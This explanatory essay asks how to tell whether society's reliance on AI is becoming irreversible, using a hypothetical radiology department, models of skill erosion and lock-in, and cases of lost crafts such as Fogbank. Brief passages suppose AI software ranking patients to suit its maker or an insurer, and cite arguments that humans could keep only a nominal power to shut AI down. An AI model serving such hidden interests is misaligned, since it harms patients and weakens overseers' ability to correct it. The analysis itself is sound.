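# How to tell whether society's dependence on AI is becoming irreversible

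## What a point of no return would be

Dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) becomes irreversible when a society can no longer go back to doing the work itself without intolerable delay, expense or disruption. Societies have become irreversibly dependent on earlier technologies, often without regret. No large city could now feed itself by horse and cart, for example. AI raises the question again because people are handing over reading, writing, diagnosis and programming, which they also need for checking and repairing their other tools.

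AI use in late 2026 varies widely between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reported that 17.8% of the world's working-age people use AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软报告* (2026), reported Microsoft's second-quarter figure as 18.8%, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots, and Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reported that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. One in five US workers told the research group Epoch AI in July that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team once gave to a coworker or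 contractor. These sources measure use differently, and none measures how the same people would manage without AI.

### The terms, in one hospital department

A hypothetical hospital department has ten radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Each reads 20 scans a day, or 200 in total. The hospital buys an AI system that marks suspicious areas and drafts the report, and within a year the same ten doctors read 300 scans a day. Over the next four years, four of them retire. The hospital does not replace them, because six can now keep up. Each of the six is out of practice and, without the AI, could read perhaps 15 scans a day and would miss more.

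| | Before AI | One year in | Five years in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scans read with AI | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Radiologists | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Scans read per day | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Scans per day if the AI stopped | 200 | 200 | 90 |

*Adoption* is the share of people or tasks that use AI. In the department, it is 100% after one year and still 100% after five. *Dependence* is how much performance would fall, and for how long, if the AI went away. If the department lost the AI after one year, its output would fall by a third. If it lost the AI after five, output would fall by 70% and stay down much longer.

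Most of that 70% comes from the smaller staff and the larger workload. Six doctors in full practice would read 120 scans a day, so those two changes account for 180 of the 210 scans lost. The other 30 come from *deskilling*, the loss of a skill that a person or group once had, through lack of practice. A group can lose a skill even when no single member does. Trainees who have only ever worked with the AI never learned to read scans without it, so the department loses that skill once the older doctors retire.

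Now suppose the hospital bought the system at an introductory price, which the supplier later triples. The hospital would never have bought it at the new price, but it pays because doing the same work without the system would take fifteen practised doctors and it has six. This is *lock-in*, a state that persists after the conditions that produced it have gone. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the word more strictly, to mean that a past choice has put the alternatives out of reach. Lock-in in the broader sense is an example of *hysteresis*, in which a system's state depends on its history, so that undoing a change in conditions does not undo the effect. Formal models of AI use can also show hysteresis. In the model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), a spell of low prices can leave a population relying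 on AI after the spell has ended.

The *point of no return* is the level of dependence beyond which going back would take longer or cost more than society could bear. A hospital has not reached it if, after giving up AI, it could live with a backlog for three months and borrow enough doctors within two. Dependence can be irreversible in this sense even if recovery is possible. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), people can still recover from complete dependence, but recovery takes far longer than institutions usually plan for.

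A single department can often go back by hiring from hospitals that still train people to read scans without AI. If every hospital has cut that training to save money, there is nobody to hire. A society can pass the point of no return while each hospital, looking only at its own position, still believes it could go back.

### The electricity objection

Someone could accept all of this and still ask why irreversible dependence is bad. Societies depend irreversibly on electricity, and few people regret it. The scan department cannot take an X-ray without power, but the hospital installs a generator for outages, and nobody asks it to maintain the skills to work without electricity. If AI turns out to be as useful and reliable as electricity, a hospital could spend its money on patients instead of on preserving its staff's ability to read scans unaided.

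This is probably right for many uses of AI. *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling* (Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo, 2025) considers a person who sometimes has AI and must otherwise do the task alone. For some tasks, that person does best to use AI whenever it is available, and for others, never to use it. The better policy depends on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often AI is available. Park and colleagues put calculators on the safe side of their threshold, but their evidence is weak. School mathematics scores fell less over two decades than their model predicted, and they count the gap as support for the model. Their conclusion still fits ordinary experience, since a person with a calculator has to set up the problem and can often notice an absurd answer.

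Irreversibility starts to matter when there is a real chance that people will need to go back to working without the technology, and here AI can differ from electricity. A power cut is obvious, and a generator supplies the same electricity as the grid. An AI system that begins to miss one kind of tumour after a hospital changes its scanners may show no sign of a fault, and doctors who can read the scans themselves are best placed to notice.

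A society may also lose an AI system because the supplier goes bankrupt, a government cuts off foreign customers, or a regulator bans a product that turns out to be unsafe. A country that loses a power station still has engineers who know how to rebuild it, because using electricity does not erode the knowledge of how to generate it. But people may well hand over the work of maintaining AI to AI itself, and they could then lose the knowledge needed to rebuild it.

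An AI system may also serve interests other than those of the people who depend on it. Unlike electricity, software that ranks scans by urgency affects which patient a doctor sees first, and the ranking may suit the maker or the insurer better than the patient. To get it corrected, the hospital must be able to go back to working without the software, or at least make a believable threat to do so, because otherwise it has little bargaining power.

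A society can let the old skill go only if failures are rare, short and easy to see, a substitute exists that would not fail at the same time, and it is hard to imagine learning anything that would make people want the old method back. Software that books appointments might qualify. Software that decides which shadows on a lung need a biopsy is a much harder case. The objection therefore has to be argued separately for each task. The absence of regret is weak support for it, because people who can no longer do the work alone have lost part of their means of comparison.

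### Three questions inside one

Whether the department could go back is three separate questions: whether its people could still do the work, whether the hospital could run without AI, and whether anyone could still decide to cut back.

A hospital can test whether its doctors have kept their skills by switching the AI off and seeing how well each one reads scans. Good results would not show that the hospital could manage without the AI. Six excellent radiologists still cannot read 300 scans a day, and by then the booking system may send every image straight to the AI, with no procedure for handing it to a doctor first. Conversely, a hospital whose own doctors have lost the skill can keep running if it sends its scans to a neighbouring hospital that does not rely on the same AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how AI failures could reach the scale of a civilisation,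 argues more generally that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

The hospital's director signed the contract and can end it. But by year five, insurers may pay only for scans that AI has checked, and courts may treat an unaided reading as negligent. Each rule can be sensible on its own, but together they leave the director with a right that nobody could use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction between delegation that people can reverse in practice and delegation that they have only a nominal right to withdraw.

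Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, builds on the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence over their societies in small steps, but supposes an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. Krook argues that even then there comes a tipping point at which relying on human decisions no longer makes sense, because people who chose for themselves would only get worse results. Krook compares this to conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who cannot. The argument assumes that the AI outperforms people at most decisions and that institutions come to prefer its choices, so it describes a possible end state but offers no way to tell how near it is.

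Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, canvassed 386 experts, of whom 45% expected people to be only a little or not at all resilient once AI plays a much larger role. Many wrote that most people would accept AI's influence passively. The sample was not random, and the result is better evidence that experts are worried than of how likely the outcome is.

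The three abilities depend on one another. People have to notice that the AI has got worse before they decide to cut back, and noticing takes unaided skill. The abilities still need different remedies. Regular practice maintains the doctors' skill, but it will not supply the missing nine radiologists or change an insurer's rules.

### Dependence on a supplier and dependence on AI

If the department's supplier fails, the hospital can buy a rival's product. The change may be slow and expensive because contracts, file formats and habits tie the staff to the old product, but it depends little on whether the doctors can read scans without AI. Economists call these obstacles switching costs, and the hospital can lower them by signing a second contract or using a common file format.

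Neither measure captures dependence on AI itself. If a department has three interchangeable suppliers but no doctor who can read a scan without AI, it can switch suppliers at any time but cannot stop using AI. Lambiotte describes skill erosion as an unusual kind of switching cost, which people bear when they stop using AI and have to rely on their own weakened skills, and which grows the longer they have used it.

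A policy meant to reduce dependence on one supplier can increase dependence on AI itself. A government that fears relying on a foreign supplier may build a national AI system, and its hospitals may then feel safe enough to use AI for more of their work. Having several suppliers may also be no safer than having one if they all build on the same model or rent the same data centres, because a single fault could then stop all of them.

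### The argument that lock-in has already begun

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argued in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that AI safety research has underexplored the risk of dependence on AI. They say it has concentrated instead on making AI systems produce the outputs people want and on regulating effects such as unemployment. They use "AI Lock-In" to mean a chain of events in which excessive reliance leads to deskilling, which reduces people's capacity to function independently and leaves society vulnerable whenever AI is unavailable or compromised. Their term is broader than lock-in in the narrow sense because it also includes dependence and deskilling.

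Kim and colleagues see this process under way in individuals, societies and nations, and they warn that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make it dramatically worse. They want preparations at each level before the dependence becomes entrenched. Their argument relies on detailed scenarios, from one person's declining skill to the failure of a country's infrastructure.

Scenarios are useful for showing how one step could lead to the next, such as how an outage that annoys one user becomes an emergency when every hospital in a country uses the same service. They cannot show how many of those steps a country has already taken. Supporting the title's claim that lock-in is in progress would require repeated measurements of what people and institutions can do with the AI switched off. The geopolitical part of the argument is also more about dependence on suppliers than on AI itself.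 A country could address that dependence by running its own models, without anyone regaining lost skills.

Researchers have made some measurements of the link between reliance and deskilling. Communications of the ACM describes a 2025 study of endoscopists who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. Without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%. Their situation is close to the scan department's, and the drop is large enough to matter to patients. But the point of no return depends on how quickly those doctors would regain the skill and whether their hospitals could manage in the meantime.

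### Why the threshold is hard to see

The imaginary hospital takes all its routine measurements with the AI running. Between year one and year five, scans per day and waiting times hold steady, and the error rate may well improve. Over the same four years, the number of scans the department could do without the AI falls from 200 a day to 90. Managers who look at the usual figures correctly see six doctors doing work that once needed many more. They have no figure for what the department could do alone, because measuring it would mean switching the AI off and accepting a worse day's work.

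Experienced staff hide the decline in unaided skill for a while. The AI performs well partly because doctors who learned to read scans without it catch its mistakes. Bainbridge raised this concern about factory-style automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that the automated systems of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies her argument to computer security. Supervising an automated system is also a poor way to practice the skills it replaces. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which operators who only watch a system lose the awareness they need to spot anomalies or step in when it fails. The process that lowers unaided skill therefore also leaves the people who might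 have reported the decline less able to do so.

Society would pass the point of no return through many ordinary decisions, each made for a good local reason, rather than through any single event. For example, a doctor retires, a training post closes, or an insurer changes a form. Researchers sometimes call this the "boiling frog" scenario, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) notes that evidence on how it would play out is still limited, especially for individuals.

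Even a hospital system that measured unaided skill could misread the result if it looked only at averages. In Lambiotte's model, two populations with the same level of AI adoption and average skill can end up differently, one returning to independent work and the other becoming wholly reliant on AI. The outcome depends on how skill is distributed between the people who use AI and those who still work without it.

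## Why stopping can be harder than starting

The hospital in the example kept paying for its AI system at a price that would have stopped it from buying one in the first place. Five mathematical models from 2026 show how a whole population could end up in the same position. Each combines how AI use spreads with how people gain and lose unaided skill, meaning how well they do a task without AI. Many of the models' numbers are illustrative, so the thresholds below describe the models and are not estimates for any country. The models show which assumptions produce lock-in, and so which facts about people would make it more or less likely.

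### Skill, imitation and crowding

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, describe a large population in which each person does a task either alone or with AI. Suppose that a fully skilled person working alone earns 1. Someone with skill *s*, a number between 0 and 1, earns *s* when working alone. Someone who uses AI earns

b − cx

where *b* is the benefit of AI and *x* is adoption, from 0 to 1. A better product or a lower price raises *b*. The term *cx* is a crowding cost. Stories, designs and ideas produced with AI tend to resemble one another, so each is worth less when many people produce them. The AI user's own skill makes no difference to their pay.

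Skill rises towards 1 in anyone who works alone and falls towards a floor, *f*, in anyone who uses AI. Averaged over everyone, this gives the first equation:

ds/dt = r[1 − (1 − f)x − s]

The left side is how fast average skill changes, and *r* sets how quickly people learn and forget. If nobody uses AI, average skill approaches 1, and if everybody does, it approaches *f*.

People choose how to work by imitation. From time to time each person compares their earnings with those of someone picked at random, and the better the other person is doing, the likelier they are to copy that person's way of working. They copy only the choice. Someone who gives up AI because a skilled colleague does well without it will earn what their own faded skill allows. People also switch at random now and then, at a rate *m*. The second equation follows:

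dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b − cx − s) + m(1 − 2x)

The second bracket is the pay advantage of using AI over working alone. It is multiplied by x(1 − x) because imitation changes adoption only when people who use AI meet people who do not. The last term pulls adoption gently towards one half because random switching takes more people out of the larger group.

Adoption therefore has two opposite effects on itself. As more people use AI, average skill falls, working alone pays less, and AI looks better by comparison. But crowding also grows, and AI pays less. A population is *bistable* if it can settle in either of two lasting states under the same conditions. In this model, that happens for some values of *b* exactly when

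1 − f − c > 8m

The skill that people lose by using AI has to outweigh the crowding cost by enough to overcome random switching. The 8 comes from the strength of random switching, 8m, when half the population uses AI, which is where it resists the feedback least. A *tipping threshold* is the value of a condition, here the benefit of AI, at which one lasting state disappears and the population moves to the other.

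### A price rise that changes nothing

In the published example, AI users eventually lose all their skill (f = 0), the crowding cost is 0.25 and the switching rate is 0.002. The left side of the condition is then 0.75 and the right side is 0.016, so the population is bistable by a wide margin. Adoption jumps when the benefit of AI rises past about 0.925, and falls back only when the benefit drops below about 0.325. The table shows where the equations settle as one population goes through a rise and two falls.

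| | Benefit of AI | Adoption | Pay with AI | Average pay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| AI improves | 0.95 | 99.7% | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| Its price goes up | 0.60 | 99.4% | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| Its price goes up again | 0.30 | 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.997 |

AI has the same benefit in the first and third rows, but almost nobody uses it in the first and almost everybody does in the third. People in the third row earn 0.35, down from nearly 1. They keep using AI because anyone who stopped would earn almost nothing at first, and colleagues who saw that would not follow.

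Adoption jumps with little warning. Just below the upper threshold, only about 5% of this population uses AI, and without random switching the share would be even lower.

The type of work also matters. Nobody pays extra for an original diagnosis, so the crowding cost of reading scans is probably close to zero. With c = 0 and the other values unchanged, the lower threshold drops to about 0.09, so people would give up AI only if it became nearly worthless. But if AI users kept about 73% of full skill, the population in the example would have only one lasting state at any price.

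A lack of coordination traps this population. If a government switched the AI off, everyone would start practising and skill would recover at the rate *r*. So a population can have tipped without having reached the point of no return, which depends on whether society could endure the time it takes for skill to recover.

### What the average leaves out

In the two equations, everyone who works alone has the population's average skill, but people who have avoided AI for years are likely to be more skilled than average. Frigerio and colleagues therefore also simulated 4,000 people, each with their own skill. When skills adapted about as fast as people changed their way of working, the thresholds moved to about 0.96 and 0.79.

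In the table's example, a benefit of 0.95 would then no longer set off the jump, and a population that had already tipped would return to working alone well before the benefit fell to 0.6. The wide gap between 0.925 and 0.325 applies to a population whose members switch back and forth so often that they all have much the same skill.

A single ratio, ρ, controls the difference. It is the speed at which skill adapts divided by the speed at which people change their way of working, so it is large when people stick to their choices. The condition for two lasting states becomes

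(1 − f)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

With the example's other values, the second state disappears once ρ passes about 2.8. Persistent habits weaken lock-in because people who keep working alone stay good at it, and their success gives others a reason to copy them. But when ρ is high, this persistence also leaves most people with either nearly full skill or almost none, so a society could avoid collective lock-in and still have its unaided skill concentrated in a small group.

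In this model, making AI output more varied reduces crowding, which is the only force holding adoption back. In one calculation with ρ = 1, cutting the crowding cost from 0.25 to 0.10 barely moved the upper threshold but lowered the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65. This means that more varied AI would be harder to give up, though no more likely to take over.

### Relearning and forgetting have different effects

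Lambiotte independently developed a closely related model in which learning and forgetting have separate speeds. In the simplest version, which leaves out crowding and random switching, a population of experts adopts AI only if using AI has a higher payoff than expert work (*b* > 1).

A return to unaided work depends on holdouts, the few people who stop using AI while everyone around them still relies on it. A holdout who has long relied on AI starts with almost no skill and improves with practice, but may go back to AI at any moment. The better they get, the more likely others are to copy them. The population returns to unaided work if each holdout wins over, on average, more than one other person before going back, much as an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Lambiotte shows that this happens when a holdout's average skill while holding out is higher than the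 benefit of using AI.

The *relearning rate*, how quickly unaided skill returns once practice resumes, sets the threshold at which people go back to working without AI. In the main example, they go back once the benefit of AI falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if they relearn twice as fast. The speed of forgetting has no effect on this threshold, because someone who gives up AI in a fully reliant population has already lost the skill. In simulations of 10,000 people, a fourfold change in the speed of forgetting also left the threshold unchanged.

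Faster forgetting instead makes it easier for a population to tip into reliance. When the benefit of AI is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust, the dividing line is 71% adoption if people forget slowly, 59% if they forget twice as fast, and 48% if they forget four times as fast.

Training for people who want to work without AI again should therefore make a return possible under more conditions. An AI tool that keeps its users thinking, and so slows their forgetting, would only give the population more time. This is because users in Lambiotte's model eventually lose all their skill, however slowly. Frigerio and colleagues find that retained skill can remove lock-in altogether, but they assume that users can keep a fixed part of it for good. A single test of AI users after six months could not show which assumption is right. Researchers would have to follow the same people long enough to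 see whether the decline levels off.

Both models also assume that experts and novices get the same results from AI. Lambiotte relaxed this assumption in a version with crowding and random switching. When a person's own skill added a moderate amount to their AI-assisted pay, the range of benefits with two lasting states shrank from a width of 0.24 to 0.05. Lock-in should therefore be weaker wherever experts get noticeably more out of AI than novices do.

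The two models share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is not strong evidence about the world. In both, anyone can meet and copy anyone else, people do not plan ahead, and AI changes only when the modeller changes it. Lambiotte found that other rules of imitation still produce two lasting states, but with different thresholds. Neither paper fits its model to data on AI use. The models also leave out an organisation's ability to order everyone back to unaided practice at once and pay them while they relearn.

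### The same averages, opposite outcomes

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people use AI, and that 600 of the 1,000 have full skill while the other 400 have none. Adoption is 70% and average skill is 0.6, however the 600 skilled people are divided between users and non-users.

In one such population, all 300 non-users and 300 of the AI users are skilled. In another, only 60 non-users are skilled, along with 540 AI users. Lambiotte ran thousands of simulations with a benefit of 0.6 and fitted a boundary between the two outcomes. The first population falls on the side that goes back to working without AI, and the second falls on the side where everyone ends up relying on it.

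Stopping can be harder than starting because people learn how well they could do without AI by watching those who work without it. If those people are mostly unskilled, AI looks like the better choice, even if AI users have skills they aren't using. Skilled AI users contribute to a return to unaided work only if they switch back, and their skill fades while they keep using AI. In these simulations, a non-user's skill counted about 2.9 times as much toward a return as the same skill in an AI user. AI users' skill counts for less when people forget faster.

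The spread of skill among non-users matters as well. The least skilled of them tend to take up AI first, which raises the average of those who remain. For populations that began at 70% adoption, Lambiotte compared several ways of predicting the outcome:

| What the forecaster knows | Share of outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Only which outcome is more common | 71.4% |
| Average skill of the whole population | 85.6% |
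| Average skill of users and of non-users | 87.8% |
| Both averages, and the spread among non-users | 96.7% |

Splitting the average in two helps little unless the forecaster also knows the spread. The last method does about as well as the randomness of the simulations allows. A real forecaster would do worse, because real populations do not follow the model's rules exactly and measurements of unaided skill always contain some error.

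### How a temporary advantage locks people in

Lambiotte also used the model to find how long a spell of low prices must last to have a permanent effect. The simulations started with a population of experts, a few of whom switched at random. The AI benefit started at 0.6, a level at which both low and high adoption can last, then rose to 1.2 for a while and returned to 0.6.

When the advantage lasted 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed with AI afterwards. When it lasted 16, 30% did, and from 17 onwards they all did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the critical period is roughly four months. This period ranged from 37 weeks when people forgot very slowly to 11 weeks when they forgot very fast. It lengthened to about 24 weeks when fewer people switched at random, because AI use then grew from a smaller base.

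When the price of AI drops for a short time, some people take it up, but most of the population keeps its skill, so working unaided is still the better option once the price goes back up. When the price stays low for longer, more people switch and their skill fades. By the time the price rises, those who try working without AI are out of practice and do badly, and the others keep using it. This can happen without a supplier planning it. An introductory offer, a subsidy or a temporary lead over human workers would have the same effect.

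Adoption can also lag well behind the rise in AI's benefit that drives it. In simulations where the benefit climbed steadily for about two years, the tipping threshold was 0.82, but adoption did not reach one half until the benefit was 1.11, a delay of 29 weeks on the weekly timescale. Someone who tracked only adoption during those weeks would have seen a population that still worked mostly without AI, even though low adoption could no longer last.

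### Learning the skill before using the tool

Lock-in does not require anyone to copy anyone else. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models a single person whose skill and reliance on a tool affect each other. With *x* now standing for the share of the work that this person hands to the tool, the equations are

ds/dt = r(1 − x)(T − s) − exs

dx/dt = gaσ(k − s)(1 − x) − [q(1 − a) + p]x

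In the first equation, skill grows with the work the person still does and fades with the work they hand over. In the second, *a* is the availability of the tool, from 0 to 1, and σ is a function that rises steeply once skill drops below *k*, the level at which the person starts to find the tool tempting. The last term covers people who stop relying on the tool, because it is unavailable or for other reasons. The letters *r*, *e*, *g*, *q* and *p* are constant rates.

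A person who is out of practice finds the tool more tempting, uses it more, and gets further out of practice. With Krakauer's baseline values, a well-trained person keeps the skill until the tool's availability passes about 0.87, but after losing it, they recover only if availability falls below about 0.38. A person who never learned the skill comes to rely on the tool once availability reaches about 0.38. Two people with the same access to the same tool can therefore end up differently, one keeping the skill and the other relying on the tool, depending on whether they learned the skill first. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators, and programming before coding agents.

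In a profession, as in the scan department, the loss may therefore come mainly through the trainees, while older members lose little even with constant access to AI.

*T* is transparency, the share of a tool's workings that a user can reconstruct mentally. A map has high transparency because using one teaches the layout of a place, while satellite navigation has low transparency because it gives instructions without showing how it chose them. In the model, transparency limits how skilled a user can be, so a sufficiently opaque tool destroys the skill of everyone who uses it, however well trained they are.

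That conclusion rests on the strong assumption that people learn only through the tool. Trainee radiologists can also learn from a senior colleague, even if nobody can follow how the hospital's AI reaches its answers. The assumption becomes more realistic as senior colleagues leave. The claim about opaque tools is therefore best read as a warning about professions that have let human teaching lapse.

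Krakauer rates the evidence for the model's two lasting states as only "moderate; indirect". That evidence comes from aviation, where pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence and then prefer the autopilot. Researchers could test the idea directly by raising and then lowering the same people's access to a tool, and checking whether their skill returned at a lower level of access than the one at which they had lost it.

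Failing to find two lasting states would not in itself be reassuring. If skills become hard enough to learn and maintain, the model has only one lasting state, in which people are less skilled at every level of access to AI. Skill would then decline steadily, without sudden tipping or hysteresis.

### Dependence as an infection

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) adapts epidemic models to divide people into non-users of language models, users, and people who have become persistently dependent on them. People move between these groups through social contact, recovery and the reinforcing effect of widespread use. In the model, once adoption passes a critical threshold, a small further increase can set off a rapid shift towards dependence and an abrupt loss of skill.

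The comparison separates using AI from depending on it. Two countries with equal adoption could differ greatly in how many users have reached the third group and in how many ever leave it. The comparison also suggests two kinds of remedy, slowing the spread and making recovery easier, which Solé and colleagues call "cognitive immunization." Lambiotte's holdouts correspond to the second remedy, since in that case recovery depends on the habit of working alone spreading.

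The analogy has a limit, since people catch a virus against their will but adopt AI because it helps them. Slowing AI's spread therefore deprives them of that help. Policies that make recovery easier do not have this drawback.

### The capability threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues warn that human skill collapses when AI reaches about 85% of human expert capability, which is the most precise of the five warnings. Of all the thresholds here, this one would be the easiest to use, because anyone can look up AI test scores, but it also has the weakest support.

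Using *s* again for skill and *x* for the share of tasks that people hand over, their equations are

ds/dt = u(s + 0.01)(1 − s)(1 − x) − vsx

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g(K − s) + px]

where *K* is the capability of AI, *u* and *v* are the speeds of learning and forgetting, and *g* and *p* set how strongly people respond to AI's advantage and to social pressure. People hand over more work when AI is better than they are or when others are doing the same.

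In these equations, the state in which people keep their full skill stays stable until *K* reaches 1. The 0.85 threshold comes instead from simulations of 100 people with random variation added. Average skill ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90 and at 0.05 when it was 0.95, and Park and colleagues put the threshold where the fall was steepest. They explain that random variation pushes people out of the stable state before *K* reaches 1. The simulated people also began with a skill of about 0.8, so they had a reason to delegate to any AI rated above that from the first step. This alone may explain why the threshold was a little above 0.8. When the researchers varied the model's other settings, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.93.

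To apply the threshold to real systems, the paper divides AI scores by expert human scores on four tests: a general knowledge test, a programming test, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and the newest model listed, from April 2025, averaged 0.96. Each ratio is capped at 1, so later models can average at most 0.04 higher. Exam scores are also a poor measure of how much of a job people hand over. And if the threshold were right, AI would have passed it in 2023, so it could not serve as an advance warning.

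The main empirical support comes from school mathematics scores. Park and colleagues fitted their model to 102 national results from 15 countries, covering 2003 to 2022, and it accounted for about 95% of the variation with only three adjustable numbers. But they fitted only the first equation and used the spread of the internet in place of delegation to AI. The fit therefore does not test the second equation, which the threshold depends on. The data also end before most pupils could have used a chatbot. Scores may have fallen because of the pandemic or changes in curriculum or population, and Park and colleagues accept that they cannot establish the cause. They call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" still to be tested in long-term studies.

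The claim of irreversibility depends on the term (s + 0.01) in the first equation. Learning in this model builds on existing skill, so someone with none relearns very slowly at first. Both Lambiotte and Frigerio et al. assume the opposite, that people with the least skill improve fastest because they have the most to regain.

Park and colleagues also overstate how slow recovery is in their own model. They write that regaining half of full skill from nothing would take about 2,000 time units, and that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Solving their equation with their values gives about 92 units, because learning speeds up once some skill has returned. Their own sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 77.8. If a time unit were a month, 2,000 units would be 167 years and 92 would be less than eight. With the same learning rate, the rule in the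 other two models gives about 14 units.

Each rule could be right for some skills. A doctor who has not read a scan unaided for five years still knows anatomy and can ask a colleague, so the first improvements should come quickly. Once a profession has lost its last practitioners, there is nobody to ask, so a slow start is more plausible. Park and colleagues draw a similar distinction. When they replaced 0.01 with 0.25 to represent an individual who remembers something, the recovery time fell from 77.8 units to 28.

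Their results on regular practice need the same caution. In simulations with *K* at 0.9, people who did one task in five without AI had 92% more skill than they would otherwise have had, but this only raised them from 0.16 to 0.31, less than a third of full skill. They passed half of full skill only when they did two tasks in five without AI. If relearning from a low level is quicker than this model assumes, less practice would be enough.

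### What to measure

The models place the thresholds at different points, and none can give a figure for a real society. They do suggest four measurements that the usual statistics on AI adoption don't include.

- Relearning rate: how quickly unaided skill returns when long-term AI users start practising again. It sets the return threshold in Lambiotte's model and largely decides how long any recovery would take. The test should include people who have lost nearly all of the skill, since that is where the models disagree. A slow start followed by faster progress would support Park and colleagues, and quick early gains that taper off would support the other rule.

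- Who holds the skill: unaided skill among people who still work without AI, measured separately from unaided skill among those who use it. Recent trainees need a separate figure too, if Krakauer is right that the order of learning decides the outcome.

- The spread of skill: whether most people are near the average or the population has split into experts and people who can do little alone. Frigerio and colleagues show that in a settled population this spread, together with adoption and the skill gap between users and non-users, reveals how much skill people lose under sustained AI use. One survey could supply all three, provided that it tested people with the AI switched off.

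- Persistence of use: how long people keep to one way of working before they change. This requires records of the same people over time, because a population in which half the people always use AI has the same adoption as one in which everybody uses it half the time. Krakauer estimates from earlier research that unused cognitive skills lose half their strength in about 48 days. Combined with the example values of Frigerio and colleagues, that would mean collective lock-in disappears if people's choices typically persist for longer than about six months, although the split between experts and everyone else would then be at its widest.

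## What lost crafts show about restoring a skill

The models differ on how quickly people can relearn a skill they have almost entirely lost. Several industries have stopped making something and later needed to make it again, and their records give some idea of how long that takes and what it costs.

### What documents leave out

*Tacit knowledge* is practical knowledge that people pass on by working together and that documents do not fully capture. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it more strictly as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

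MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on designers' recollections and the history of how nuclear weapons spread to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing them. They concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat some of the inventing. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

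Later weapons programmes had more information to work from and still struggled. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes how the Soviet Union had documents from a spy, yet took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original project. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. Neither case isolates the effect of missing tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build an entire nuclear industry and the new American laboratory was trying unfamiliar designs.

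The main objection to the uninvention argument is that one country after another reinvented the missing knowledge. Dennis concludes that lacking this knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but makes early failures more likely and the work slower and more expensive. People who start again also know that success is possible, which the first inventors did not.

Some tacit knowledge stops being necessary because engineers build it into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. It once worked only for a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine to do it. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) asks instead how a country could make the loss of its nuclear weapons as permanent as possible. Ritchie treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of this, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions and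 changing what the weapons mean to people.

"Uninvented" is therefore too strong a word if it suggests that nobody could recover the skill. The claim still holds if it is about how long recovery would take and how much it would cost, which also define a point of no return.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead that US submarines carry. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and stopped in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US warheads, started a programme to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more Fogbank.

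The agency no longer knew how to make it. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant.

Fuller records would not have been enough. Los Alamos's own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), explains that the original raw material contained an impurity the product needed, and that modern suppliers' cleaner processing removed it. The workers of the 1980s did not know the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded this or told their successors.

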